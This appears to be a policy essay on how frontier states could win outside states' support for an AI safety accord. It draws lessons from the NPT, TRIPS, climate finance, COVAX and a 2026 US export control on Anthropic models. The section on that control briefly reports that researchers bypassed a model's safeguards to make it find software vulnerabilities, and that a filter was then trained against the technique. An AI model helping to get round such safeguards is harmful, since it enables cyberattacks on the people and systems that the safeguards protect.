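### Nuclear aid and disarmament

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. All but five of them (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian sites. In return, Article IV commits parties that have nuclear technology to help others use it peacefully, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Neither article sets an amount or a date.

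The IAEA's technical cooperation programme delivers much of the help. In 2024 it reached 151 countries and territories, mostly with projects in health, nutrition and farming, on a total of €135.4 million, or less than €0.9 million each on average, according to the IAEA. Most of the money comes from a voluntary fund, which received 95 per cent of its €96 million target that year even though 50 of the agency's 177 members paid nothing, according to its accounts. The promise has therefore been kept on a small scale. But the benefits have not always been reserved for countries that joined the treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which had never joined, from their usual restrictions.

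The help may also have worked against the treaty's purpose. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found that countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Learning to make or handle reactor fuel provides some of the skills that a weapons programme needs.

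One reply is that causation may run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle training under a civilian label. Statistical controls can account for wealth or hostile neighbours, but not for a secret intention. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also drive the result. And doubling a small risk may leave it small. If one country in 200 would start a weapons programme in a given year without help, and one in 100 with it, 99 of every 100 recipients would still not start one that year.

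Nicholas Miller's more reassuring study, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Miller argued that such programmes attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. He studied power programmes, not IAEA assistance, so his finding and Brown and Kaplow's could both be correct. Brown and Kaplow's result concerns the assistance closest to weapons work and is not evidence against helping cancer clinics. An AI programme could likewise distinguish sharing training methods from paying for hospital software.

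The disarmament promise is harder to judge because the treaty does not define what would fulfil it. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. Most of that fall came from cuts by Washington and Moscow, and it is uncertain how much the NPT contributed. Military stockpiles have since begun to grow. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that they hold 9,745 of the remaining warheads, about 130 more than a year earlier. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* notes that American and Russian arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

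The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and states without nuclear weapons could press for more because they could let it lapse. They gave up that power in 1995, when the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. Alongside the extension, the members agreed to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and to work for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

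They can still complain at the review conferences, normally held every five years, but the last three ended without an agreed outcome. Before the most recent one closed on 22 May 2026, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). One deleted passage stated that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

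The conference failed less because of those cuts than because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons, which Iran refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that single regional issues also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences, which is a good reason not to blame the three failures on broken disarmament promises alone. But the 2015 issue was the Middle Eastern zone, which was itself promised in 1995.

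The non-nuclear states also lost a modest gain in the breakdown. The draft would have set up face-to-face discussions of the nuclear powers' own progress reports at the next conference, in 2031, which would have made it easier to hold those powers to account. The United States proposed adopting the section on the review process by itself, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this. China's delegate objected to picking out one part of a package, so the dispute over Iran also prevented agreement on these discussions.

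States disappointed with the NPT have rarely left it, probably because it also protects them from their neighbours' nuclear ambitions. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. More often, disappointed states refuse to accept further obligations. Brazil's defence strategy of 2008 ruled out new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has resisted the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers in May 2026 that it was wrong to assume others would uphold non-proliferation while disarmament stood still.

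An AI accord could suffer more than the NPT from members that stay but refuse changes. A ban on nuclear weapons can stand unchanged for decades, but a compute threshold needs regular revision, which members who felt cheated could block.

### Patent rules in return for textile and farm access

In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, developing countries accepted rules on intellectual property known as TRIPS. These required them to grant 20-year patents, including on medicines, though many of them had not previously allowed patents on medicines. In return they expected better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods, which tariffs, subsidies and import quotas had long protected. The bargain was not wholly voluntary, since the United States had threatened trade sanctions against countries whose patent laws it considered weak.

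Importing countries had ten years to remove their textile quotas. In 1995 they had to free goods making up 16 per cent of their 1990 import volume, followed by another 17 per cent in 1998 and 18 per cent in 2002. The remaining 49 per cent could wait until 1 January 2005. Importers chose which goods to free, and they mostly began with products that had never been under quota, so exporters saw little benefit until the last day. The importers kept their promise to end the quotas on schedule, although the United States and the EU soon put temporary limits on some Chinese clothing.

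The farm promise had more numerical detail but achieved less. Rich countries had to cut their farm tariffs by an average of 36 per cent over six years, and each tariff by at least 15 per cent. A simple average is easy to manipulate. A country with four farm tariffs could cut the three that mattered by 15 per cent each, abolish a fourth that was only 4 per cent, and report an average cut of just over 36 per cent. Governments had also converted their quotas into tariffs using prices from 1986 to 1988, when world prices were low, so many of the new tariffs started very high. Rich countries could therefore meet these precise targets without opening their most protected markets very far.

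Developing countries also got extra time to apply the patent rules. Most had until 2000, or until 2005 for medicines that their law had not previously covered. The poorest countries had longer, and the WTO has since extended their deadlines. Enforcement was more unequal. A country that ignored TRIPS could face trade penalties under the WTO's dispute system, but the rich countries' offer to help with the cost of the new rules was not enforceable. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated in *Implementation of Uruguay Round Commitments* (2000) that carrying out just three of the agreements, on customs valuation, food safety and intellectual property, could cost a country around $150 million. For many of the least developed countries, that was more than a year's development budget.

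The disappointment shaped the next round. Developing countries brought a long list of complaints about the existing agreements to the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle, which collapsed partly over these complaints. Governments began the Doha Round in 2001 by promising to put development at its centre. At Cancún in 2003, many developing countries refused to negotiate new rules on investment, competition and government purchasing. Of the four new subjects proposed, only customs procedures survived, and developing countries agreed to rules on it on terms that reversed the order of the Uruguay bargain.

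### The $100 billion climate pledge

At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, developed countries committed to a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries. They tied the money to "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", offering it in exchange for emission plans and reports on them. The money could come from public or private sources, and no text set each country's share.

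The OECD, which counts the money for the donors, reported $83.3 billion for 2020 and $89.6 billion for 2021. The total first passed the goal in 2022, at $115.9 billion. Donors therefore met the goal two years late, with a combined shortfall of about $27 billion. Because the goal was collective, no single government was in breach, and each could say it had done its part.

The count is in dispute. Of the 2022 total, $91.6 billion was public money, $21.9 billion was private investment that public money had attracted, and the rest was export credits. Loans made up 69 per cent of the public part, and the OECD counts them at full value although borrowers have to repay them. If a development bank lends $100 million on terms that make the repayments worth $80 million today, the borrower has received $20 million of help, but the OECD counts $100 million. Oxfam, using a stricter method, put the real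 value of the 2022 support at between $28 billion and $35 billion. The OECD's method follows the loose wording of the pledge, so both figures can be right, and the dispute is over what governments promised in 2009.

The missed deadline soured later talks. In Glasgow in 2021, governments recorded their "deep regret" that the goal had not been met, and developing countries cited the failure when rich countries asked them for deeper emission cuts. Many developing countries' national plans include cuts that they will make only with foreign support. At the 2024 conference in Baku, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. Developed countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, and the $1.3 trillion became an appeal for money from all public and private sources. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, called the outcome an "optical illusion". At 3 per cent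 annual inflation, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $217 billion bought in 2024.

The new goal repeats the main weaknesses of the old one. It is collective, it mixes public and private money, and it falls due more than a decade after the promise, when few of the ministers who made it will still be in office. In January 2025, two months after the Baku text, President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and revoked its plan for international climate finance. Developing countries had accepted the goal despite its weaknesses because the alternative was no new goal. Governments sometimes accept promises they do not believe, and because of their doubts they offer little in return.

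### Vaccine doses

COVAX, an international scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for all countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022 and had delivered nearly two billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

Promises from individual governments did worse at first. In October 2021 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that rich countries had delivered 261 million of the 1.8 billion doses they had pledged to donate, or about one in seven. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly because they were close to expiry, according to UNICEF. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

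The main causes were money and timing. Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers in 2020, while COVAX was still raising funds, so the companies owed their early doses to those governments. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in March 2021 India restricted vaccine exports as its epidemic grew. Few governments have sent a scarce medicine abroad while their own citizens were waiting for it. An AI benefit could become scarce in the same way, for example if a wave of cyberattacks made every government want the same defensive tools and the computing power to run them.

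Developing countries had not given up anything specific in return for the doses, so the episode shows more about whether rich governments deliver in an emergency than about bargains. It still changed later bargaining. India and South Africa had asked the WTO in October 2020 to suspend intellectual property rules for the pandemic, and members agreed on a much narrower exception in June 2022. In the pandemic talks, poorer countries later demanded binding contracts with manufacturers instead of relying on governments' goodwill.

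### The June 2026 cut-off of American models

AI now has its own case, a June 2026 US government order that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying system, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. It did so after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities.

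Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in showing this, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

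The restriction is over, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

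Critics focused on trust. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, which Brookings published on the day access returned, Kerry (2026) argued that the order had undermined Washington's programme to export American AI. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance drove foreign customers to seek alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration changed its rules on collecting intelligence, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. A short interruption can have lasting effects if it reveals what a government can do. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the order made the reasoning behind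 the export programme look irrelevant to current decision-makers. The R Street Institute objects in *The Fable Fiasco* that the government published no criteria and gave no notice.

So far, the evidence of damage is mostly statements by officials and commentators. European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", but nobody has shown how many customers left. Kerry counts some 46 countries funding about 135 projects for AI under their own control, but many of those began earlier. The United States had not promised anyone continuous access, so it broke no treaty.

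Washington responded by offering some countries better terms. Lutnick suggested at the G7 summit in June that "trusted partners" could get privileged access, according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*. The Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that countries will receive different versions of the same systems as a result, with the most capable reserved for a few. If that happens, a treaty promising "access to frontier models" would need to specify which version.

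The case also poses a problem for anyone who wants both safety limits and guaranteed access. A safety accord has to let somebody withdraw a dangerous model quickly, so it cannot promise that a service will never stop. It could require safety suspensions to apply equally to domestic and foreign users, since a model too dangerous for one group is presumably too dangerous for the other. The June order targeted only foreigners, and Americans lost access because of a practical difficulty that better identity checks would remove. Under an equal-treatment rule, a frontier state could not use a safety suspension as a bargaining tool without cutting off its own companies.

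### Ways to make promises firmer

Delivering the benefits in advance is the simplest remedy, and the vaccine case shows why it matters, since the buyers who paid early got the early doses. But the donor must not be able to switch the benefits off. A five-year subscription to Fable 5, bought for a health ministry on the day of the model's release, would have stopped working three days later. A power station or data centre on the recipient's own territory would have kept running, though a data centre may still need spare parts and software updates from abroad. The drawback for frontier states is that a recipient can leave the accord once it has received everything.

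**Escrow** protects both sides by giving the money to a third party, which releases it as each side meets its obligations. In the three-state example, the frontier state F would deposit the 3 that the access programme costs. F could then no longer gain by signing and refusing to pay, and it would get back what remained if G broke the limits. The third party has to be beyond the control of both governments. In 2023 the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian oil money to move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, for food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said that they and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran draw on it. A fund that holds dollars, or that uses banks with American business, would face the same risk. Legislatures also dislike paying years in advance.

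**Automatic levies** take the yearly funding decision away from parliaments. The international funds that compensate victims of tanker oil spills collect contributions directly from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea a year. Governments only report who those companies are. An AI fund could collect a small charge on advanced chips or on frontier developers' revenue. If the levy covered $400 billion of chip sales a year, a charge of 0.5 per cent would raise $2 billion.

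A levy depends less on politics than budget contributions do, but more on markets. The UN's Adaptation Fund was meant to get its money from a 2 per cent share of the carbon credits from projects in developing countries. Those credits traded at around €20 in 2008 and for less than €1 by the end of 2012, so the fund's income collapsed and it had to ask governments for donations. A levy on chips would raise less if prices fell or if developers moved to suppliers outside the accord. A national legislature could also repeal the levy, but repealing a law openly is harder than quietly leaving a payment out of a budget.

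**A fixed term** gives outside states leverage after they sign. If an AI accord lapsed after ten years unless its members renewed it, frontier states would have to show by then that they had delivered the promised benefits. The NPT had a fixed term until 1995. But a dispute over money could end the safety limits when the term expired. Drafters could limit the damage by letting only the outside states' obligations lapse, though frontier states would have little reason to agree to stay bound alone.

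**Obligations that start after help arrives** go furthest in removing the timing problem. The best-developed example is the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, the customs treaty that grew out of the one new subject to survive Cancún. Members agreed on it in Bali in 2013. It requires faster and more predictable customs procedures, such as publishing import rules and processing documents before goods arrive. Each developing country sorts the provisions into three categories for itself:

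- Category A contains provisions that it will apply as soon as the treaty takes effect, or a year later if it is one of the least developed countries.
- Category B contains provisions that it will apply after a transition period, on a date that it chooses.
- Category C contains provisions that it can apply only after a transition period and with outside help.

For Category C, the country says what help it needs, then reports with its donors on the arrangements before it sets a final date. If it expects to miss a date, it can warn the committee that runs the agreement and get an extension. If it still lacks the capacity after that, five independent experts examine the case, and other members cannot bring a dispute during the review. Under the treaty, a country that continues to lack the capacity to apply a provision need not apply it until it has acquired that capacity.

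Donors agree only to "facilitate" help on terms that both sides accept, so the agreement does not force them to pay. It protects countries that receive no help by giving them no obligations under Category C.

That changes the incentives on both sides. In the three-state example, if G's obligations begin only when the access arrives, G gets +2 with delivery and 0 without, so it can join even if it doubts that delivery will happen. If the accord needs G, F gets nothing until it delivers, so it is no longer tempted to sign and then withhold the access. The Montreal Protocol's clause on help that failed to arrive worked similarly, but a country had to invoke it after falling short, whereas Category C makes the condition part of the obligation from the start.

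The treaty entered into force on 22 February 2017, after two-thirds of the WTO's members had ratified it, and nearly all have now done so. According to WTO tracking, members had put about four-fifths of all commitments into effect by the mid-2020s, with the least developed countries further behind. That record is impressive for a treaty whose members set many of their own deadlines. WTO research in 2023 estimated that the agreement had increased trade by more than $230 billion, though that figure depends on a model of what trade would have been without the agreement.

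Linkage still delayed the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement. In July 2014 India blocked adoption of the legal text until it got better assurances about its public food stocks, an issue covered by the same Bali package. Members settled the matter that November. Even when an agreement includes a mechanism that makes promises of help more credible, a government can still hold the agreement up to get something else.

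Customs reform is also a favourable subject because faster borders help the reforming country as well as its trading partners. Recipients therefore wanted to finish the reforms, and donors' exporters gained when they did. Limits on training frontier models offer an outside state no such return, and a delay in applying them could be dangerous in a way that slow customs clearance is not.

The categories would therefore suit only some AI obligations. A state could immediately name an official to receive incident reports, as a Category A duty. It could put testing the models sold in its market, or inspecting its data centres, in Category C, and start once it had trained staff and a budget. A ban on training above the threshold would have to apply everywhere from the first day, because a developer could otherwise move to a country that was still waiting for help. Most outside states have no such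 developer, so the ban would have little effect on them now, but it is also the obligation for which they most want something in return, and Category C would give them no protection there.

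## What outside states can withhold and frontier states can offer

Escrow and delayed obligations can make a bargain more believable, but only if each side can withhold something the other wants. An outside state lacks this leverage if a frontier state can get the same thing elsewhere, and a frontier state lacks it if the outside state can get the promised benefit without signing.

The alternatives also limit how much a state can ask for. Suppose an American company could build a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for $10 billion, and its next-best site, in Norway, would cost $10.4 billion. The UAE can then ask for concessions worth up to $400 million. If the cost in Norway falls to $10 billion, the UAE can ask for nothing, although the company needs a data centre as much as before.

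### Where the computing power is

Tanner and colleagues report a UN estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent and China about 15 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, which would leave about 10 per cent for everybody else. Suppose those supercomputers contained 10 million chips of the kind described earlier. The other states would then have a million. About 32,000 such chips can reach 10²⁶ operations in three months, so a million would be enough for 31 projects of that size at once. In practice those chips belong to many owners, who use them for other work. But an accord between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier training and still miss a dangerous project elsewhere.

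### What outside states hold

A few states in the chip supply chain hold the strongest assets. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory used with them. Frontier developers could not replace any of these suppliers quickly.

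Their governments would still find it hard to use this position to win concessions. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can block its exports too. A refusal to sell new machines would take years to have much effect, because existing factories would keep making chips. A South Korean embargo on memory chips would work faster, but it would hurt some of the country's most valuable exports and send customers to the American company Micron.

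These states matter more for checking compliance. Several treaty proposals rely on members tracking chip shipments. If Taiwan took no part, a developer could fill a secret data centre with chips that no inspector had counted. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object to its signing a treaty as a state. Tanner and colleagues note that Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement. Taiwan could endorse a safety accord in the same way if Beijing tolerated it.

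Gulf states have energy, land and money to invest, but so do other countries, and the best chips for a Gulf data centre come from American companies under American export rules. The UAE's most useful asset lately has been its support in the Iran conflict. A headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reported that the United States had relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after that support. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said in June that "current events" made the two countries' AI partnership more meaningful, according to The National (2026). If Washington gives chips as a reward for wartime support, it has less left to offer the same state for accepting safety limits.

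Minerals look more promising for poorer states. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price rose sharply after it suspended exports in February 2025. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, and China refines most of the gallium and rare earths that matter more for electronics. American officials want other suppliers, which gives mineral producers some leverage, but Pax Silica is already reducing it. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan were among ten partners that joined in June 2026. A government that has promised its minerals in return for investment cannot easily offer them again for a say over frontier AI.

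Talent is harder still to withhold, because researchers choose where they work and many of India's have already left.

India's best asset is its market. In a 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press, Wiaterek and Snoeij described India as the largest open market for the technology giants and the second-largest market for OpenAI. They thought India might use this position to demand access on its own terms, and called for research into what other developing countries could bargain with.

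A company's profit in a market limits what the government there can demand. If OpenAI made a profit of $500 million a year in India, it would accept conditions that cost it $200 million a year but leave if they cost $600 million. Smaller countries could raise their limit by acting together. ECFR recommends common procurement rules to combine the buying power of the G7 economies, and developing countries could try the same. But this pressure falls on companies, and an international agreement also needs the consent of their governments.

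Small low-income states have equal votes in the UN General Assembly, but the United States and China can negotiate elsewhere. Wide support would still help the two countries, because it would make trade restrictions on non-members look less like the work of a cartel. They would probably not provide a large fund in exchange for that support.

A state can also threaten to host developers who want to escape the limits, but at present only states with electricity, capital and access to chips could do so credibly, such as the Gulf states and perhaps India. Small countries can sell a similar service in shipping because a ship needs little beyond paperwork from the country that registers it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, although owners in other countries control nearly all of that tonnage. An AI developer would have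 to get the chips first, and 32,000 of them need about 45 megawatts of reliable electricity.

### Whose absence would defeat a narrow accord

Cheaper training would change who can make that threat. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a project that now takes 32,000 chips for three months would take 4,000 after three years and 1,000 after five. At $30,000 a chip, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, compared with nearly $1 billion for 32,000. They would need about 1.4 megawatts, which many cities could supply.

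| States | What they can withhold | If they stay out now | If they stay out once training is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Consent to limits on most frontier training | The accord fails | The accord fails |
| Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | Chip supplies and records of sales | Secret data centres become harder to find | Matters less, because 1,000 chips are easy to hide or resell |
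| Gulf states | Sites, energy and capital | One or more large projects could escape | Could host evaders, but so could many others |
| India | Its market, and increasingly sites | The accord survives, with a growing gap | Could host many evaders |
| Small low-income states | Votes and approval | The accord survives | Any one of them could host an evader |

As training became cheaper, leverage would therefore shift from the chip suppliers to countries such as Kenya. Small states would not necessarily get rich, because there would be so many of them. In the earlier three-state example, F gained 6 from the accord and paid 3 for G's access, so it could afford two such states but not 100. With that many hosts, frontier states would have more reason to threaten them with trade penalties than to pay them all.

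Cheaper training also brings only today's capabilities within reach, and the leaders will have more capable models by then. That lead helps against cyberattacks, since defenders can repair the flaws that an older model can find. It helps much less against biological weapons, because people would be nearly as vulnerable to a new pathogen in five years as they are now.

This forecast gives frontier states a reason to seek signatures early, when outside states still have little to give up, but it also gives outside states a reason to wait. An early deal therefore has to include benefits that last, or a right to reopen the terms when computing costs fall.

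### What frontier states can still keep back

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make access to frontier models a weaker reward for joining an agreement. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Alicia García Herrero says that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot give away their models' weights as a strategy to win users, especially in developing countries, where cost matters more than small differences in benchmark scores.

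A free model can remove a country's reason to join an accord. The developing country G in the earlier example gave up 2 by joining and received access worth 4. If a free model already gives G 3 of those 4, the access programme adds only 1, and G loses 1 by signing.

A health ministry that downloads a free model still needs hardware to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each. At $30,000 a chip, the ministry would spend $450,000 before paying for the rest of the servers, electricity or staff. It could rent the model from a cloud company instead, but the company could cut off its access.

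Computing power is therefore a better reward than access to a model, and the United States has a clearer advantage in it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a shortage in China of the best chips for training models, running them and evaluating their safety. China can share a model at almost no cost, but every chip it sends abroad is one its own companies cannot use.

García Herrero also doubts that giving models away is good business. Nobody can charge much for a model that others offer free, and intense competition keeps Chinese companies' profits low. If they ran short of money and stopped publishing weights, access to closed models would regain its value as an incentive. Copies already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind the closed models.

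Early access to a frontier model is an advantage only until an open model catches up. If that takes six months, a farm advisory service can usually wait. For a team defending a power grid, those six months may be the most valuable part of the offer, because attackers will have the open model afterward.

Open-weight models can substitute for the AI access a frontier state offers, but not for money. A country that has already received one grant may find the next slightly less useful, but it can still spend another $10 million, while a second chatbot of similar quality adds little.

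### Two offers without limits

China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica both offer outside states something without asking them to limit dangerous AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the Chinese-led body, among them Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African states and 12 Asian ones (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania, Togo and others followed in late July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

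The agreement aims to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives, alongside wider access to the technology. But the ministry's summary does not mention any duty on members to test or limit their own systems. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) reports that the agreement covers the body's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, and that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

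Members may not receive much. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, points out that little is known about the organisation's funding or how it will work. She thinks it mostly combines help that China already gives bilaterally. Xi has promised training, regional cooperation centres and a weather-warning system that uses AI.

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 24 after its June summit and 25 by August (ITIF, 2026). The State Department presented it as the first time countries had organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. In March the Carnegie Endowment noted that Pax Silica offered trusted partners the full range of AI technology, with no licensing requirements yet.

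The initiative's separate AI statement commits its 35 signatories to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement does not legally prevent them from joining a safety accord, but they could cite it as a reason to refuse.

The closest thing to a safety condition was the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners, including South Korea, India, the UAE and Qatar, signed in November to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories agreed to protect technology from outsiders, not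 to limit what they build themselves.

Some of this work could still serve a safety accord. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned American platform that would record where chips and minerals come from and speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Inspectors looking for secret data centres would want similar records, although China is unlikely to trust a system that only America's partners run.

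### How unconditional offers lower the price

G would accept a safety accord only if its limits take away no more than the accord adds to what G would have anyway. If access is worth 4 to G and nobody else offers it, G would accept limits with a burden of up to 4. If a rival gives G equivalent services worth 3 without asking for anything in return, G would accept a burden of at most 1. Frontier states would then have to promise something different, or much more of the same, to get the limits that G would once have accepted.

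Outside states can also gain benefits from both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese-led agreement in July. CEIAS's Blablová adds that Washington's changing rules on foreign access may make China look like the steadier partner, which would weaken any American offer that depends on promised future service.

Neither frontier state has much reason to add safety conditions alone. Suppose ten outside states each choose one supplier, and each customer is worth 1 to the supplier it chooses. If the United States and China both insist on safety limits, each wins five customers and gains 3 in safety, for a total of 8. If only one drops the condition, the safety gain disappears, and that state wins all ten customers and gets 10 while the other gets nothing. If both drop it, each gets 5. Each state does better by dropping the condition whatever the other does, but when both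 drop it, they end up worse off than if both had kept it.

The result changes if they care enough about safety. With a safety gain of 6 each instead of 3, keeping the condition brings 11, more than the 10 from dropping it. Each would then keep the condition as long as it expected the other to do the same. The safety gain is probably small while outside states have so little computing power, but it should grow as training gets cheaper.

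Rival suppliers have cooperated before to stop buyers from shopping around for the loosest terms. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main nuclear exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for their sales. But in 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, a customer that Washington badly wanted.

An AI version could put conditions on only some technology. The United States and China could agree to withhold training methods and large amounts of unsupervised computing power from states outside the limits, while continuing to compete to sell hospital software. Outside states could still use published weights, so the arrangement would work only if China also agreed on which models its companies should not release.

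### Which benefits add the least danger

Frontier states need to offer incentives that non-members cannot easily get and that do not make a catastrophe more likely, but few benefits meet both conditions well.

| Benefit | Could a state get it without joining? | Danger from sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Partly, from other donors | Low, unless it pays for a frontier programme |
| Electricity and internet connections | Partly, from development banks | Low |
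| Health, farming and education services | Mostly, by using open models | Low |
| Repairs to its own computer systems | Sometimes, but slowly | Very low |
| Supervised computing power | Only by paying for it | Low while supervision lasts |
| Early access to the newest models | Not for some months | Moderate, since users can attack as well as defend |
| Training methods | Partly, from published research | High for states close to the frontier |

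Security help is the safest benefit for a frontier state to offer, provided that the state shares the repairs and not the model that found the flaws. But it is a weak incentive to sign, because the frontier state would struggle to withhold it from non-members. Attackers can use an unprotected hospital network in one country to reach companies in another, so the frontier state has its own reasons to repair that network. Dennis and colleagues make the same point about defensive tools, and compare them with the satellite-tracking data that the United States shares even with China to prevent collisions in orbit.

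Money and supervised computing power do better on both counts. The chips for a regional centre with 1,000 of them would cost about $30 million, so chips for 50 such centres would cost $1.5 billion. One year's income from the chip levy described earlier would cover that, although buildings, power and staff would cost extra. China would find this offer hard to match for now because it is short of good chips.

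Supervision would have to continue for as long as the centres ran. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halved every year, then after five years each centre could, in three months, train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The programme would have been safe when it was first offered as a reward for signing, but by then it would have given 50 regions the means to break the limits.
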